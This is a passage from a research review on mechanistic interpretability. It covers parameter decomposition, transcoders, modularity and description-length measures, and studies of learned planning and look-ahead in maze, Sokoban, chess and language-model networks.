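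The description is much shorter than the network only if we describe one input at a time. Each subcomponent takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers to describe, depending on the matrix, so 205 of them take at most about 787,000, less than 3% of the roughly 28 million in the original matrices. But all 9,972 would take between 15 and 38 million, so the full list may be longer than the weights it describes. VPD optimises for short descriptions of what each input uses, which isn't the same as finding the shortest description of the whole network.

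The short descriptions also lose some accuracy. The original model's average prediction loss was 2.71 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). With all the subcomponents on, the loss was 2.72. With only the important ones on, it was 2.94, so encoding the text would take about a third of a bit more per token. The original model had already reached that loss after about 12% of its training. With random ablations of the unimportant subcomponents, the loss was 2.84, which the original model reached after about 27% of its training.

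The importance function may also account for part of the result. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model has. It takes activations from every layer as input, so it could in principle compute the model's answer and then select whichever subcomponents happen to produce it. A powerful alignment map had the same problem, since it could run the proposed algorithm itself.

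Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this kind of cheating. They say that almost perfect reconstruction with only the selected subcomponents would be trivial if they trained for it directly. Ablating subcomponents in any combination makes cheating harder, because the function that selects subcomponents can force them to stay on but not off. An answer encoded in the choice of which subcomponents to switch off would therefore fail the ablation tests.

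### How robust is the decomposition?

The decomposition's performance on those tests depends on how much time the optimiser has to find damaging ablations. The measure is the KL divergence between the original and ablated models' next-token predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical and increases as they diverge.

| Steps of adversarial optimisation | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
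| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would score at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the optimiser has made the predictions far worse than uniform guessing using only supposedly unimportant subcomponents, so the decomposition isn't, strictly speaking, mechanistically faithful.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to survive every ablation. A network can store more circuits than it has neurons, and the inactive ones then add a little noise. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add 0.01 to an output or subtract 0.01 from it. If the signs are random, the total typically has a magnitude of about 1. But an optimiser that ablates only the negative ones can raise the total to about 50. We wouldn't usually say the network is using all 10,000 circuits just because someone could choose that ablation.

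That is a good reason not to demand perfect robustness, but it may not explain all of the failure. The damage at 320 steps occurred even though the test makes the optimiser use the same settings for all 128 text sequences in a batch, to stop it from exploiting noise in individual inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much greater robustness is possible, and suggest requiring only enough to cover the ablations people are likely to make when they study or edit a model. They don't know how much robustness it takes to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole network.

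### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders are the main alternative to VPD. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, using a few features from a large dictionary. A cross-layer transcoder also contributes to the outputs of later layers. Both replace part of the network with a different, usually much wider one, whereas VPD keeps the original architecture.

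With the standard training for each method, VPD increased the model's loss less than either kind of transcoder for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting those parts. However, VPD is trained to reproduce the model's final output, while transcoders are usually trained to reproduce the output of each layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's overall lead disappeared. In one setting, the best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

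These transcoders did well only when each received the original model's activations, as in training. When they instead received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders, loss increased by between 2.9 and 3.5. Transcoders trained with those errors did badly without them, apparently because they had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which the original layers don't do. VPD's increase in loss stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 throughout. This stability is better evidence for VPD than its lead under standard training, though the comparison isn't entirely even because VPD trained on about 13 billion tokens and the transcoders on 500 million.

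VPD also seems to avoid splitting features. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time. These were counted differently from the 9,972 figure. The transcoders used nearly all of their dictionary, whatever its size. The number of parts VPD finds therefore seems to depend more on the network than on the number of subcomponents available.

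The parts themselves are less stable. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent in one run with the most similar one in another. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. The patterns that the subcomponents respond to matched better, at 0.52, but per-layer transcoders with standard training reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, the list of parts depends partly on chance, but different lists might still support the same conclusion. For example, two runs could divide the maze network's weights differently and both show that it stores a move for each cell.

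### The price of a component

Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so a mechanism that covers several layers must consist of several subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues group them using minimum description length. If there are k groups, and group i contains r_i rank-one matrices and is important s_i times, the total to minimise is

Σ s_i × (log2 k + α r_i).

A group counts as important if any of its members is. Whenever a group is important, the description must include its name, which takes log2 k bits, and its contents, which add α to the total length for each rank-one matrix. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges pairs, usually choosing one of the merges that shorten the description most. It then picks the stage at which further merging stops shortening the description.

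The value of α largely determines what counts as one component. Suppose that two subcomponents are each important s times, and that when one is important, the other is too with probability c. As separate groups they cost 2s(log2 k + α). The merged group is important (2 − c)s times, so it costs (2 − c)s(log2 k + 2α) if k is large enough for its change not to matter. Merging is therefore cheaper if

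α < c/(1 − c) × (log2 k)/2.

With 10,000 groups and α = 1, merging two subcomponents shortens the description if c is above 13%. With α = 10, c has to be above 60%, and with α = 100, above 94%. If α is zero, the shortest description puts the whole network in a single group, because naming the only group takes no bits.

If α were the actual number of bits in a rank-one matrix, at 8 bits per number, the larger matrices would take about 31,000 bits each, and merging subcomponents would almost never shorten the description. Bushnaq and colleagues instead use α to express how much we care about short explanations of single inputs, compared with reusing the same components across many inputs. That is reasonable, but it makes the number of components depend partly on the reader, as the interpretation cost did in compositional description length. They didn't tune α carefully and rarely used the groups,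 because the subcomponents were usually clear enough on their own.

### Short weights and short computations

Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that VPD minimises the description length of the weights that each input uses, which is only a proxy for the length of the computation's description. A network that applies the same weights 200 times needs no more weights than one that applies them once, but its computation can be much longer.

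A list of active subcomponents also leaves out how they interact. The 205 needed for an average token form 20,910 pairs, and in many of those pairs the two subcomponents could affect each other wherever the network does more than add. Preliminary results suggest the interactions are simpler than they could have been, but Bushnaq and colleagues consider this far from conclusive. Their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular input. Nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph alone, so the graph isn't yet a description of the algorithm.

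They know of no general measure of how computationally simple a subcomponent is. Rank and frequency of use are substitutes, and the four large subcomponents of the maze table show that rank alone can be a very poor one. Byrnes noticed the same difference in AlphaZero, between its billion stored numbers and the algorithms it runs when it plays.

### Would a planner come apart into its steps?

None of these papers decomposes a network that researchers believe is planning. They use toy models, GPT-2-small and the 67-million-parameter language model, in which Bushnaq and colleagues study behaviours such as attending to the previous word, choosing a pronoun and closing brackets.

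A good decomposition of a maze network could probably distinguish a lookup table from a general procedure, because a table needs different parts for every cell, while a search would use many of the same parts everywhere. But the horizontal-then-vertical rule also uses the same parts everywhere, so finding reused parts wouldn't distinguish search from a simple heuristic. That would require working out whether the parts generate and compare several routes.

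Minimality may not help much with that, because it separates parts that different inputs use. A planner might generate routes, evaluate them and select one on every input. If the subcomponents for these three steps are always important together, c is 1 and the clustering rule merges them whatever the value of α. They might stay separate if the network performed the steps at different positions in a text, since the algorithm counts subcomponents as important together only when they are important at the same position. A method based on connections instead of use, such as a modularity score, might also keep them separate.

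The subtracting network has this problem on a small scale. If we treat the total difference between the routes as its output, almost every input needs all of the network's weights, so minimality gives no reason to prefer one division of those weights to another.

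## Is the most modular description the right one?

Clustering looks for modules, which are groups of parts that interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest. It might separate a goal from a planner even if a network always uses them together.

A network that searches might have one module that represents the goal and another that plans. In a maze, the planner needs little more than the exit's position from the goal module, so the two would need few connections between them. In a network that follows heuristics, the goal would be spread across the network, and someone would have to study most of it and its environment to work out what the rules achieve. One suggestion in discussions of mesa-optimization is therefore to divide a network into clusters and look for one that evaluates states of the world.

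### Scoring a division into groups

Clustering methods treat a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges. The usual score for a division into groups is Newman's modularity,

Q = Σ [ e/E − (d/2E)² ].

The sum runs over the groups. For each group, e is the number of edges inside it and d is the number of edge ends at its nodes. E is the number of edges in the whole graph. The first term is the share of the graph's edges that lie inside the group. The second is the share we would expect if each node kept the same number of edges but its edges were connected at random.

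A graph has two groups of four nodes. Every node has an edge to every other node in its group, and one more edge joins the two groups. The graph has 13 edges in total, and each group has six internal edges and 13 edge ends. Dividing the nodes into these two groups gives a modularity of Q = 2 × (6/13 − (13/26)²), or about 0.42. Putting all eight nodes in one group gives Q = 0.

Description length is another way to choose a division. *An information-theoretic framework for resolving community structure in complex networks* proposes choosing the number of modules that minimises the length of the modular description plus the information still needed to reconstruct the graph. This is the two-part code again, with the division as the hypothesis.

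The eight nodes form 28 pairs, 13 of which have an edge. Without groups, stating the number of edges takes 4.9 bits and identifying which pairs have them takes 25.2, for a total of about 30. With groups, assigning the nodes takes 8 bits. There are then 12 pairs inside the groups and 16 between them. Stating how many of the 12 have an edge takes 3.7 bits, and because they all do, identifying which ones takes no more. Stating how many of the 16 have an edge takes 4.1 bits, and identifying the one that does takes 4. The total is about 20 bits, 10 fewer than without groups.

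The two groups score better by both methods here, but Q is poorly suited to finding a goal. Q can't exceed 1 − 1/k for k groups, so even a perfect division into a goal module and a planning module scores at most 0.5. If the goal module has only 1% of the edge ends, the limit is 0.02. A goal can be about that small, as the piece values in Toledo Gutiérrez's chess program are.

The table network for the 100 × 100 maze scores much higher. If each hidden unit also has its own input, the network consists of four parts, one for each move, with no connections between them. If the moves are equally common, Q is 1 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.75. A network that only looks up its moves therefore scores higher than any network with one goal module and one planning module can.

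### Groups in random graphs

A high Q may not even mean that a graph has groups. In *Modularity maximization considered harmful*, Peixoto (2021) took random graphs of 1,000 nodes with five edges each and looked for the division with the highest Q. He found 15 apparently clear groups, although he had generated the graphs without favouring any group. Divisions chosen at random scored close to zero, as they should.

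The formula compares a division with what chance would produce, but it doesn't account for searching a huge number of divisions for the best one. Peixoto compares this to p-hacking, where a researcher tests many patterns and reports only the ones that look significant.

A description that divides a network into groups has to include the bits that specify the division. Assigning 1,000 nodes to 15 groups takes about 3,900 bits. If the best division puts 55% of the 2,500 edges inside groups, compared with about 7% expected by chance, knowing the division saves only about 3,000 bits on the edges. The shortest description therefore has no groups.

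Maximising Q can also miss groups that are there. In one of Peixoto's examples it found only 18 of 30 groups, while a method based on statistical inference, which is equivalent to minimising description length, found them all. The eight-node graph shows why. Suppose it is part of a larger graph, and each group of four has one further edge to the rest. Merging the two groups changes Q by

1/E − 14²/(2E²),

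which is positive once the whole graph has more than 98 edges. The groups are as distinct as before, but the highest Q now treats them as one. A small goal module in a large network could disappear in the same way.

These problems also occur in real networks. Peixoto maximised Q on 263 networks from various fields and on randomised versions that kept each node's number of edges. The number of groups found in the randomised version correlated strongly with the number found in the original. Very different divisions of the same network can also have nearly the same Q, so the one with the highest Q may not be representative of the rest.

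Minimum description length handles randomness better, but it may not find modules in the ordinary sense. Its general form allows any pattern of connections that shortens the description. In a network where every neuron connects only to the layers before and after it, an obvious way to shorten the description is to group the neurons by layer. That grouping is accurate but doesn't identify a goal. Analysts can restrict the method to groups with dense internal connections, but that is also a choice made before looking at the network. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018), which compares 16 clustering methods, cites a theorem that no method can be the best on every input.

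### Clusters in trained networks

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) tested image classifiers after pruning, which removes most of a network's weights. It divided each network into four clusters and compared it with 320 copies with the weights shuffled within each layer. Every network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies. The same was true of two-thirds of the networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

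*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to more networks, usually with 12 clusters and 50 shuffled copies. Its score, the normalised cut or n-cut, is the share of each cluster's connection weight that leads outside the cluster, added up over all the clusters. A lower score means the clusters are more separate. The two groups of four score 2/13, or about 0.15.

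Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share that leads outside. These are the figures for pruned networks with ten clusters, compared with 320 shuffled copies each:

| Training | Trained | Shuffled | Networks that beat every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 71% | 74% | 10 of 10 |
| MNIST with dropout | 67% | 74% | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70% | 73% | 9 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST with dropout | 65% | 73% | 10 of 10 |

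Dropout switches off random neurons during training. The difference from the shuffled copies is very reliable but small. About two-thirds of a typical cluster's connection weight leads outside it, so these clusters are very different from the two groups of four. With only two clusters, as we would want for a goal and a planner, none of the networks was significantly more clusterable than its shuffled copies.

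Results for other networks varied. Six large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of their 100 shuffled copies, but small convolutional networks often weren't. Filan and colleagues also trained networks to give the last digit of the sum of two digits, a task in which a network could process each digit separately before combining them. These networks were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies than networks that saw two examples of the same digit, but their n-cuts were no lower.

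None of this shows that a cluster does anything in particular. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) distinguishes structural modularity, which is about connections, from functional modularity, which requires parts with specialised and fairly independent roles. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tests for such roles by disabling one cluster at a time. If accuracy drops more than it does when a random group of neurons is disabled, the cluster is important. If the drop is concentrated in a few classes of image, the cluster's neurons probably work together on those classes.

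Engineers can also train a network directly to form clusters, but the clusters may not have useful roles. When Filan and colleagues added a penalty for poor clusterability to small pruned networks, the n-cut (which is lower for more clusterable networks) fell from 7.11 to 5.51, and test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that enforcing clusterability damages accuracy and leaves the modules without meaningful roles in the task.

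### Modules that the neurons don't show

A network can also have separate functions without separate clusters. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. The task doesn't require the inputs to interact, but ordinary training mixed them in the early layers and separated them again in later ones. Adding the same amount of noise to every neuron didn't prevent this, because it acts like a penalty on large weights, and that penalty is no higher when the inputs are mixed. Noise that grew with a neuron's activity did produce four clusters, although stronger noise also made the networks less accurate.

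For the networks that mixed their inputs, "four independent functions" would still be a good short description of what they compute. Someone who looked only for clusters of neurons would miss that description.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for modules among combinations of neurons instead. They use double dissociation, a test from neuroscience in which damaging one part impairs task A but not task B, and damaging another part does the reverse. They applied it to recurrent networks, which update an internal state step by step. The networks were trained on 11 tasks, including responding in the direction opposite a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger.

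In networks whose neurons' outputs level off at high inputs, Saha and colleagues got a dissociation score of 0.00 when they selected neurons by how much their activity varied during each task, and 0.08 when they searched for a better selection. The score rose to 0.37 when they rotated the space of activations and then disabled directions in it, and to 0.47 when they replaced the rotation with a more general linear map. Networks with another kind of neuron scored between 0.59 and 0.73 with every method.

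So whether a network is modular can depend on which combinations of neurons count as possible parts, much as its shortest description depends on the coding language. The components found by parameter decomposition raised the same issue, since they often spanned several attention heads. But I don't think this makes modularity a matter of taste. Saha and colleagues tested the parts by disabling them on held-out data, and a linear map is too weak to perform most tasks itself. The claim that some linear map separates these two tasks is therefore a claim about the network, and it could have been false.

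The vision results are less direct. Researchers looked for a "style" part and a "content" part in one image model, then checked which images were neighbours in each. Neighbours in the style part shared a style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content part did, compared with 1.1 times when the parts had to be made of whole neurons. This shows the information is separable, but they didn't disable either part to see what the model could no longer do.

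Double dissociation is also hard to apply to a goal and a planner. Saha and colleagues had to name two tasks in advance and score them separately. A network needs both its goal and its planner for every good move, so damaging either one ruins the same behaviour.

### Sharing a part or keeping two copies

Even with perfect knowledge of the parts, the shortest description may not be the most modular. A short program states a routine once and reuses it wherever it is needed, which connects parts that would otherwise be separate.

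Suppose each node in the eight-node graph is a routine that takes 100 bits to state. One group of four represents the goal and the other plans. The edge between the groups links two copies of a routine that both groups need, which measures the distance between cells. Replacing the copies with one shared routine leaves seven nodes and 12 edges, and makes the program about 100 bits shorter. But the Q of the best division into groups falls from 0.42 to 0.22, and using groups to describe the edges now saves less than 1 bit, down from 10.

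| Program | Routines (bits) | Best Q | Bits saved by grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 800 | 0.42 | 10 |
| One shared copy | 700 | 0.22 | 0.8 |

The shortest description therefore has one shared routine, while the most modular has two copies. Preferring short or modular descriptions is not evidence about which program the network runs. A transformer may contain several copies of a routine, in which case the longer, more modular description would be the accurate one. A recurrent network can use the same weights at every step and may have only one copy.

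Some kinds of search also need a lot of communication between the goal and the planner. A maze planner needs only the location of the exit, but a chess program that evaluates positions as it searches has to send each one to the part that scores it and get a number back. If a network did this, the two parts might have so many connections between them that a clustering method would group them into one module.

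### Moving the goal

Editing a stored goal, like the exit in the maze example, is a more direct test of modularity than counting connections. If the network has a separate part for its goal, it should pursue the new goal about as competently as the old one.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried this on a network with 3.5 million parameters. Other researchers had trained it to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

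About halfway through the network is a layer with 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. They then replaced those channels' activations with ones from a different maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split changed in 40% of cases. If it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's position, though they seem to carry something else too. The average change in move probabilities over the whole maze differed less. It was 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere and 0.88% when it was in the same place.

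Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, often sent the network towards the corresponding part of the maze, even past the real cheese. This is much closer to editing a stored exit than an entry in a table, because one change affected moves in many squares.

The redirection was only partial. Mini and colleagues measured it as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct route to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average over all targets was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. A network with a probability of 0.647 at every step would follow a ten-step route without a mistake about 1% of the time. Redirection worked worst for targets far from the network's usual path to the top-right corner. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track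 the cheese in ways that the 11 channels don't cover.

Mini and colleagues also subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese. This made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, and it often behaved as if there were none. Adding the difference didn't make it more likely to go to the cheese. This suggests that the edits change the network's representation of where the cheese is, which is closer to a belief than to a goal. Nobody replaced the attraction to cheese with an attraction to something else.

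For deciding whether the network is searching, this matters less than what the later layers do with the position. They take a location and produce moves towards it, but the horizontal-then-vertical rule would do the same, and editing the rule's target would immediately redirect its moves. A successful redirection therefore shows that a network has a replaceable target, which a heuristic can also have.

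Walls make the test more informative. These mazes have no loops, so each square has only one direct route to it, which often leads away from the target at first. A network that could reach any edited target would need some general way of finding routes. This network's failures far from its usual path might mean that it lacks one. They might also mean that the corner attracts it more strongly than distant cheese does, since it sometimes doesn't go to real cheese that is far away.

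The network's choices between the cheese and the corner are some evidence for heuristics. Three distances predicted them with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. One was the number of steps to the cheese, which a route planner should use. Another was the straight-line distance, which helped predict the choice even after accounting for the number of steps. An ideal planner would have no reason to prefer cheese that is nearby but behind a wall. But a network could use a rule of thumb to choose its target and then search for a route, so this evidence isn't decisive either.

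The network's representation of the cheese can be edited, as we would expect of a goal module, but it is spread over at least 11 channels and some unknown circuits, as we would expect of heuristics. The network therefore fits neither of the simple pictures that make modularity attractive. Mini and colleagues call its goals "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". Someone who accepted only the most modular description would have looked for a single goal module, which this network doesn't seem to have.

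## What do detailed studies of apparently planning networks show?

Researchers could steer the maze network towards new places, but nobody could show that it compared routes. Better evidence of planning comes from networks that play Sokoban, because researchers have followed their plans square by square as they form.

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The levels in these studies have four boxes and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares. The networks share an architecture called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which has three layers with 32 channels each. Each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The network runs through all its layers three times before each move. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning and give it no model of how boxes move.

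### Reading a plan from the activations

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a DRC network plans or whether its skill comes from "complex learned heuristics". They define an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. This definition is close to the narrow sense of search.

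They trained probes on the network's activations at one square at a time. One probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which side. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square, and in which direction. Each probe had only 160 weights, but they did far better than similar probes given the board instead of the activations. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store its plan for each square in the activations at that square.

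The decoded directions formed routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the network began with a direct route that didn't work and replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate over the 15 extra passes through the layers. A rule that fixes the whole route at once wouldn't produce this improvement, but a chain of rules applied over several passes might.

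To test whether the agent follows these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the agent to walk in half of the levels and for it to push the last box along in the other half. They then edited the activations to represent "never" along the short route and to direct the agent or the box onto the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent solved by the long route, with edits in random directions as a control.

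| Layer edited | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The agent clearly acts on what the probes decode. There is less evidence that it evaluates its plans, because that evidence comes from individual levels in which a plan improved. A network could also revise a route without comparing it with another.

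### How local rules build a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read the plan of another trained DRC network without probes. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 as path channels. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means a box there will go right.

The network updates each square from the 3 × 3 block around it. The weights for this are called a kernel, and the same kernel applies at every square. Together the kernels do the following:

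1. They activate path channels on the squares next to boxes and targets, which starts a route at each end.
2. They extend the routes. One kernel copies "push right" one square to the right, so a route grows forwards from its box. Another copies it one square to the left, so a route grows backwards from its target. Weaker kernels pass activation to a different direction, which produces a turn.
3. They add negative activation at walls and targets, which stops a route from running through the one or past the other.
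4. They carry negative activation back along a route that has hit an obstacle, which weakens the choice that led there.
5. They make the directions at each square suppress one another, so that the strongest wins.
6. They copy the box's route into channels for the agent's own movement, from which other channels pick out the next move.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a box can go up or right from a junction. "Up" has an activation of 1.0 and "right" has 0.6, but the way up ends at a wall three squares away. The wall's activation is −2, and each update passes 90% of the activation back one square. After three updates, −1.46 reaches the junction and lowers "up" to −0.46, so "right" now has the higher activation. The network has dropped a plan because of where it led, even though no part of the network processed the whole corridor.

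Something like this happened in a 20 × 20 level. A route growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, turned a corner and hit a wall. Negative activation then travelled back to the junction, and the route grew along the other branch until it met the route from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the activations at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the test on moments from 512 levels when a plan had faded next to a square with negative activation. Making that activation positive stopped the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves and 48.9% in the channels for the next few moves, where negative activation also has other uses.

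The researchers tested how the network chooses between directions in a level with two equally good routes. Both routes were active at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When they cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

### Is the Sokoban network searching?

The network seems to search when it chooses a route for a single box. It generates several possible routes, weakens those that hit obstacles, favours those that connect with a target and selects one. The horizontal-then-vertical rule does none of this, because it only ever produces one route.

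The network takes whichever route connects first and most strongly. This is usually the shorter one because routes grow a square at a time, but the network doesn't compare lengths, even though its training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it a route of 13 squares and one of 7, each complete except for its last two squares, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. An ordinary program that spreads outwards from a cell also finds the shortest route without comparing lengths, so this doesn't rule out that the network is searching. But the description "it searches for the shortest route" predicts the wrong choice in the first test.

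Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, with a learned value function that differs from its reward. Their evidence for the search is stronger than their evidence for a separate objective. The network has no distinct goal module or planning module. The activations of the path channels serve as both the plan and its score, and the preference for short routes isn't stored separately.

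The researchers tested how much of the network this account covers. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier updates cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing random sets of 37 path channels, to match the size of the other group, cut it by 41.3%. In 86.3% of attempts, editing the box channels made the agent switch to a move the researchers had chosen. Editing the agent's own channels worked 53.2% of the time, partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels.

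However, 21 channels have no label, and nobody can yet explain how the network decides to leave one box for another and come back, which it sometimes does to save steps. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change the chosen plan for no good reason. A pure search account leaves out these quirks and the preference for straight lines. A pure heuristic account can include them all by listing each kernel, but it leaves out the fact that the rules together produce workable routes on boards the network never saw in training.

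### Looking ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a tree search written by its engineers. The network also plays strongly without the tree search, which raises the question of whether it does some searching of its own. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues gave the first detailed evidence in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They used puzzles that have one clearly best line of play and are hard to solve without considering later moves, and kept only those the network solved.

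Three kinds of test supported look-ahead:

- They changed the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, and copied activations from the changed board into the original run one square at a time. The square where the player's next move but one would end had an unusually large effect on the first move. (Counting the opponent's reply, this is the third move.)
- They cut a single connection that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square, and this made the correct first move much less likely.
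- A probe could predict the third move from the activations before anyone had played the first.

They tested look-ahead along only one line of play, and say they did not test whether the network compares several lines, "what one might call *search*". A network could follow the obvious continuation for a few moves without considering any alternative. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead. He also reports evidence that it considers several sequences of moves, although how far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

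In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) divided a newer Leela network into sparse features, much as transcoders do, and found which features influenced each candidate move. They listed the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. On average, 7.05% of all the features on either list were on both. The figure was 1.63% when the network was confident, and it would be 0.17% for random sets of features.

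We would expect separate features for rival moves if the network processes several candidates in parallel. But the network's last step calculates each move's score from the piece's starting and ending squares, which alone encourages some separation. A large collection of rules about particular squares would also show this separation.

The main example in Lin and colleagues' study is a position in which White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn move that captures a knight and gives check. One feature represents the squares that an enemy rook defends. When Lin and colleagues copied it onto the pawn's square, so that the pawn seemed protected, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. The network's output therefore depends on whether the opponent could recapture. They then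 removed a feature that detects White's own pawn on a distant square, and the probability rose to 90.6%. Search would explain the effect of the rook's defense, but it doesn't explain this second result, because the distant pawn has no bearing on the checkmate.

### A solution that the network finds and then drops

The largest gap between look-ahead and behaviour appears in Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek's *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). They studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues and tested which move it would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, the network ranked the right move first at a middle layer but a different move first at the end. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", nearly half of which end in checkmate, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles chosen by similar criteria.

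The network still looks ahead in forgotten puzzles, but something other than look-ahead decides the move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three earlier tests to check whether look-ahead fails in these positions. Probes still predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, cutting the one connection for look-ahead affected the correct move more than cutting the same attention head's other 4,095 connections combined.

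The likely cause of the forgetting is a bias towards safe play. The correct move begins a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, but the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Its late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit solved 519 more and lost 129. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than restore forgotten answers.

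Neither description fits this network by itself. "It looks ahead and picks the best line" is wrong on every forgotten puzzle, because it predicts the correct move and the network plays a different one. "It prefers safe moves" predicts the final choice better but leaves out that the network found the solution a few layers earlier. An accurate description needs both, and a rule for which of them prevails. Sandmann and colleagues can't yet supply that rule because they don't know how the network implements its preference for safety.

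### Arithmetic without the algorithm

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues report that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, rather than with an algorithm like the one taught in school for addition. For example, they classify one neuron by the range the result must fall in and the pattern its digits must match. The tokens this neuron promotes most include "5", "05" and "005", but also unrelated numbers such as "948". Yet the school algorithm for addition is short, so the shortest description of a system that adds correctly would surely include it.

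Such rules can combine to produce an answer. Suppose a model has to calculate 47 + 38. One group of neurons promotes every answer from 80 to 89, and another promotes every answer that ends in 5. The only number that both groups promote is 85.

This is a real counterpart of the network that stores a maze's moves. A table of all sums of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries of about 11 bits each, while an addition program might take a few hundred bits. If the model always added correctly, the program would be by far the shortest description of its answers, but it would misdescribe the steps the model takes to reach them. It also wouldn't help us predict which answers would get worse if someone disabled a few neurons, but a list of the heuristics would.

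A rule for the size of the answer plus a rule for its last digit is arguably an algorithm for addition, but its parts apply less widely than Sokoban kernels. A Sokoban kernel applies at every square and every update, so a few kernels handle routes of many shapes. A neuron that promotes answers from 80 to 89 doesn't help with 347 + 238, and larger numbers need more neurons.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

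Several studies from 2026 look for planning in language models that write rhyming couplets. A model that plans might choose its rhyme at the end of the first line and then write a second line that leads up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) divides this into forward planning, in which the model represents the rhyme in advance, and backward planning, in which the words in between make the rhyme easier to reach. It requires evidence of both and reports it for 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

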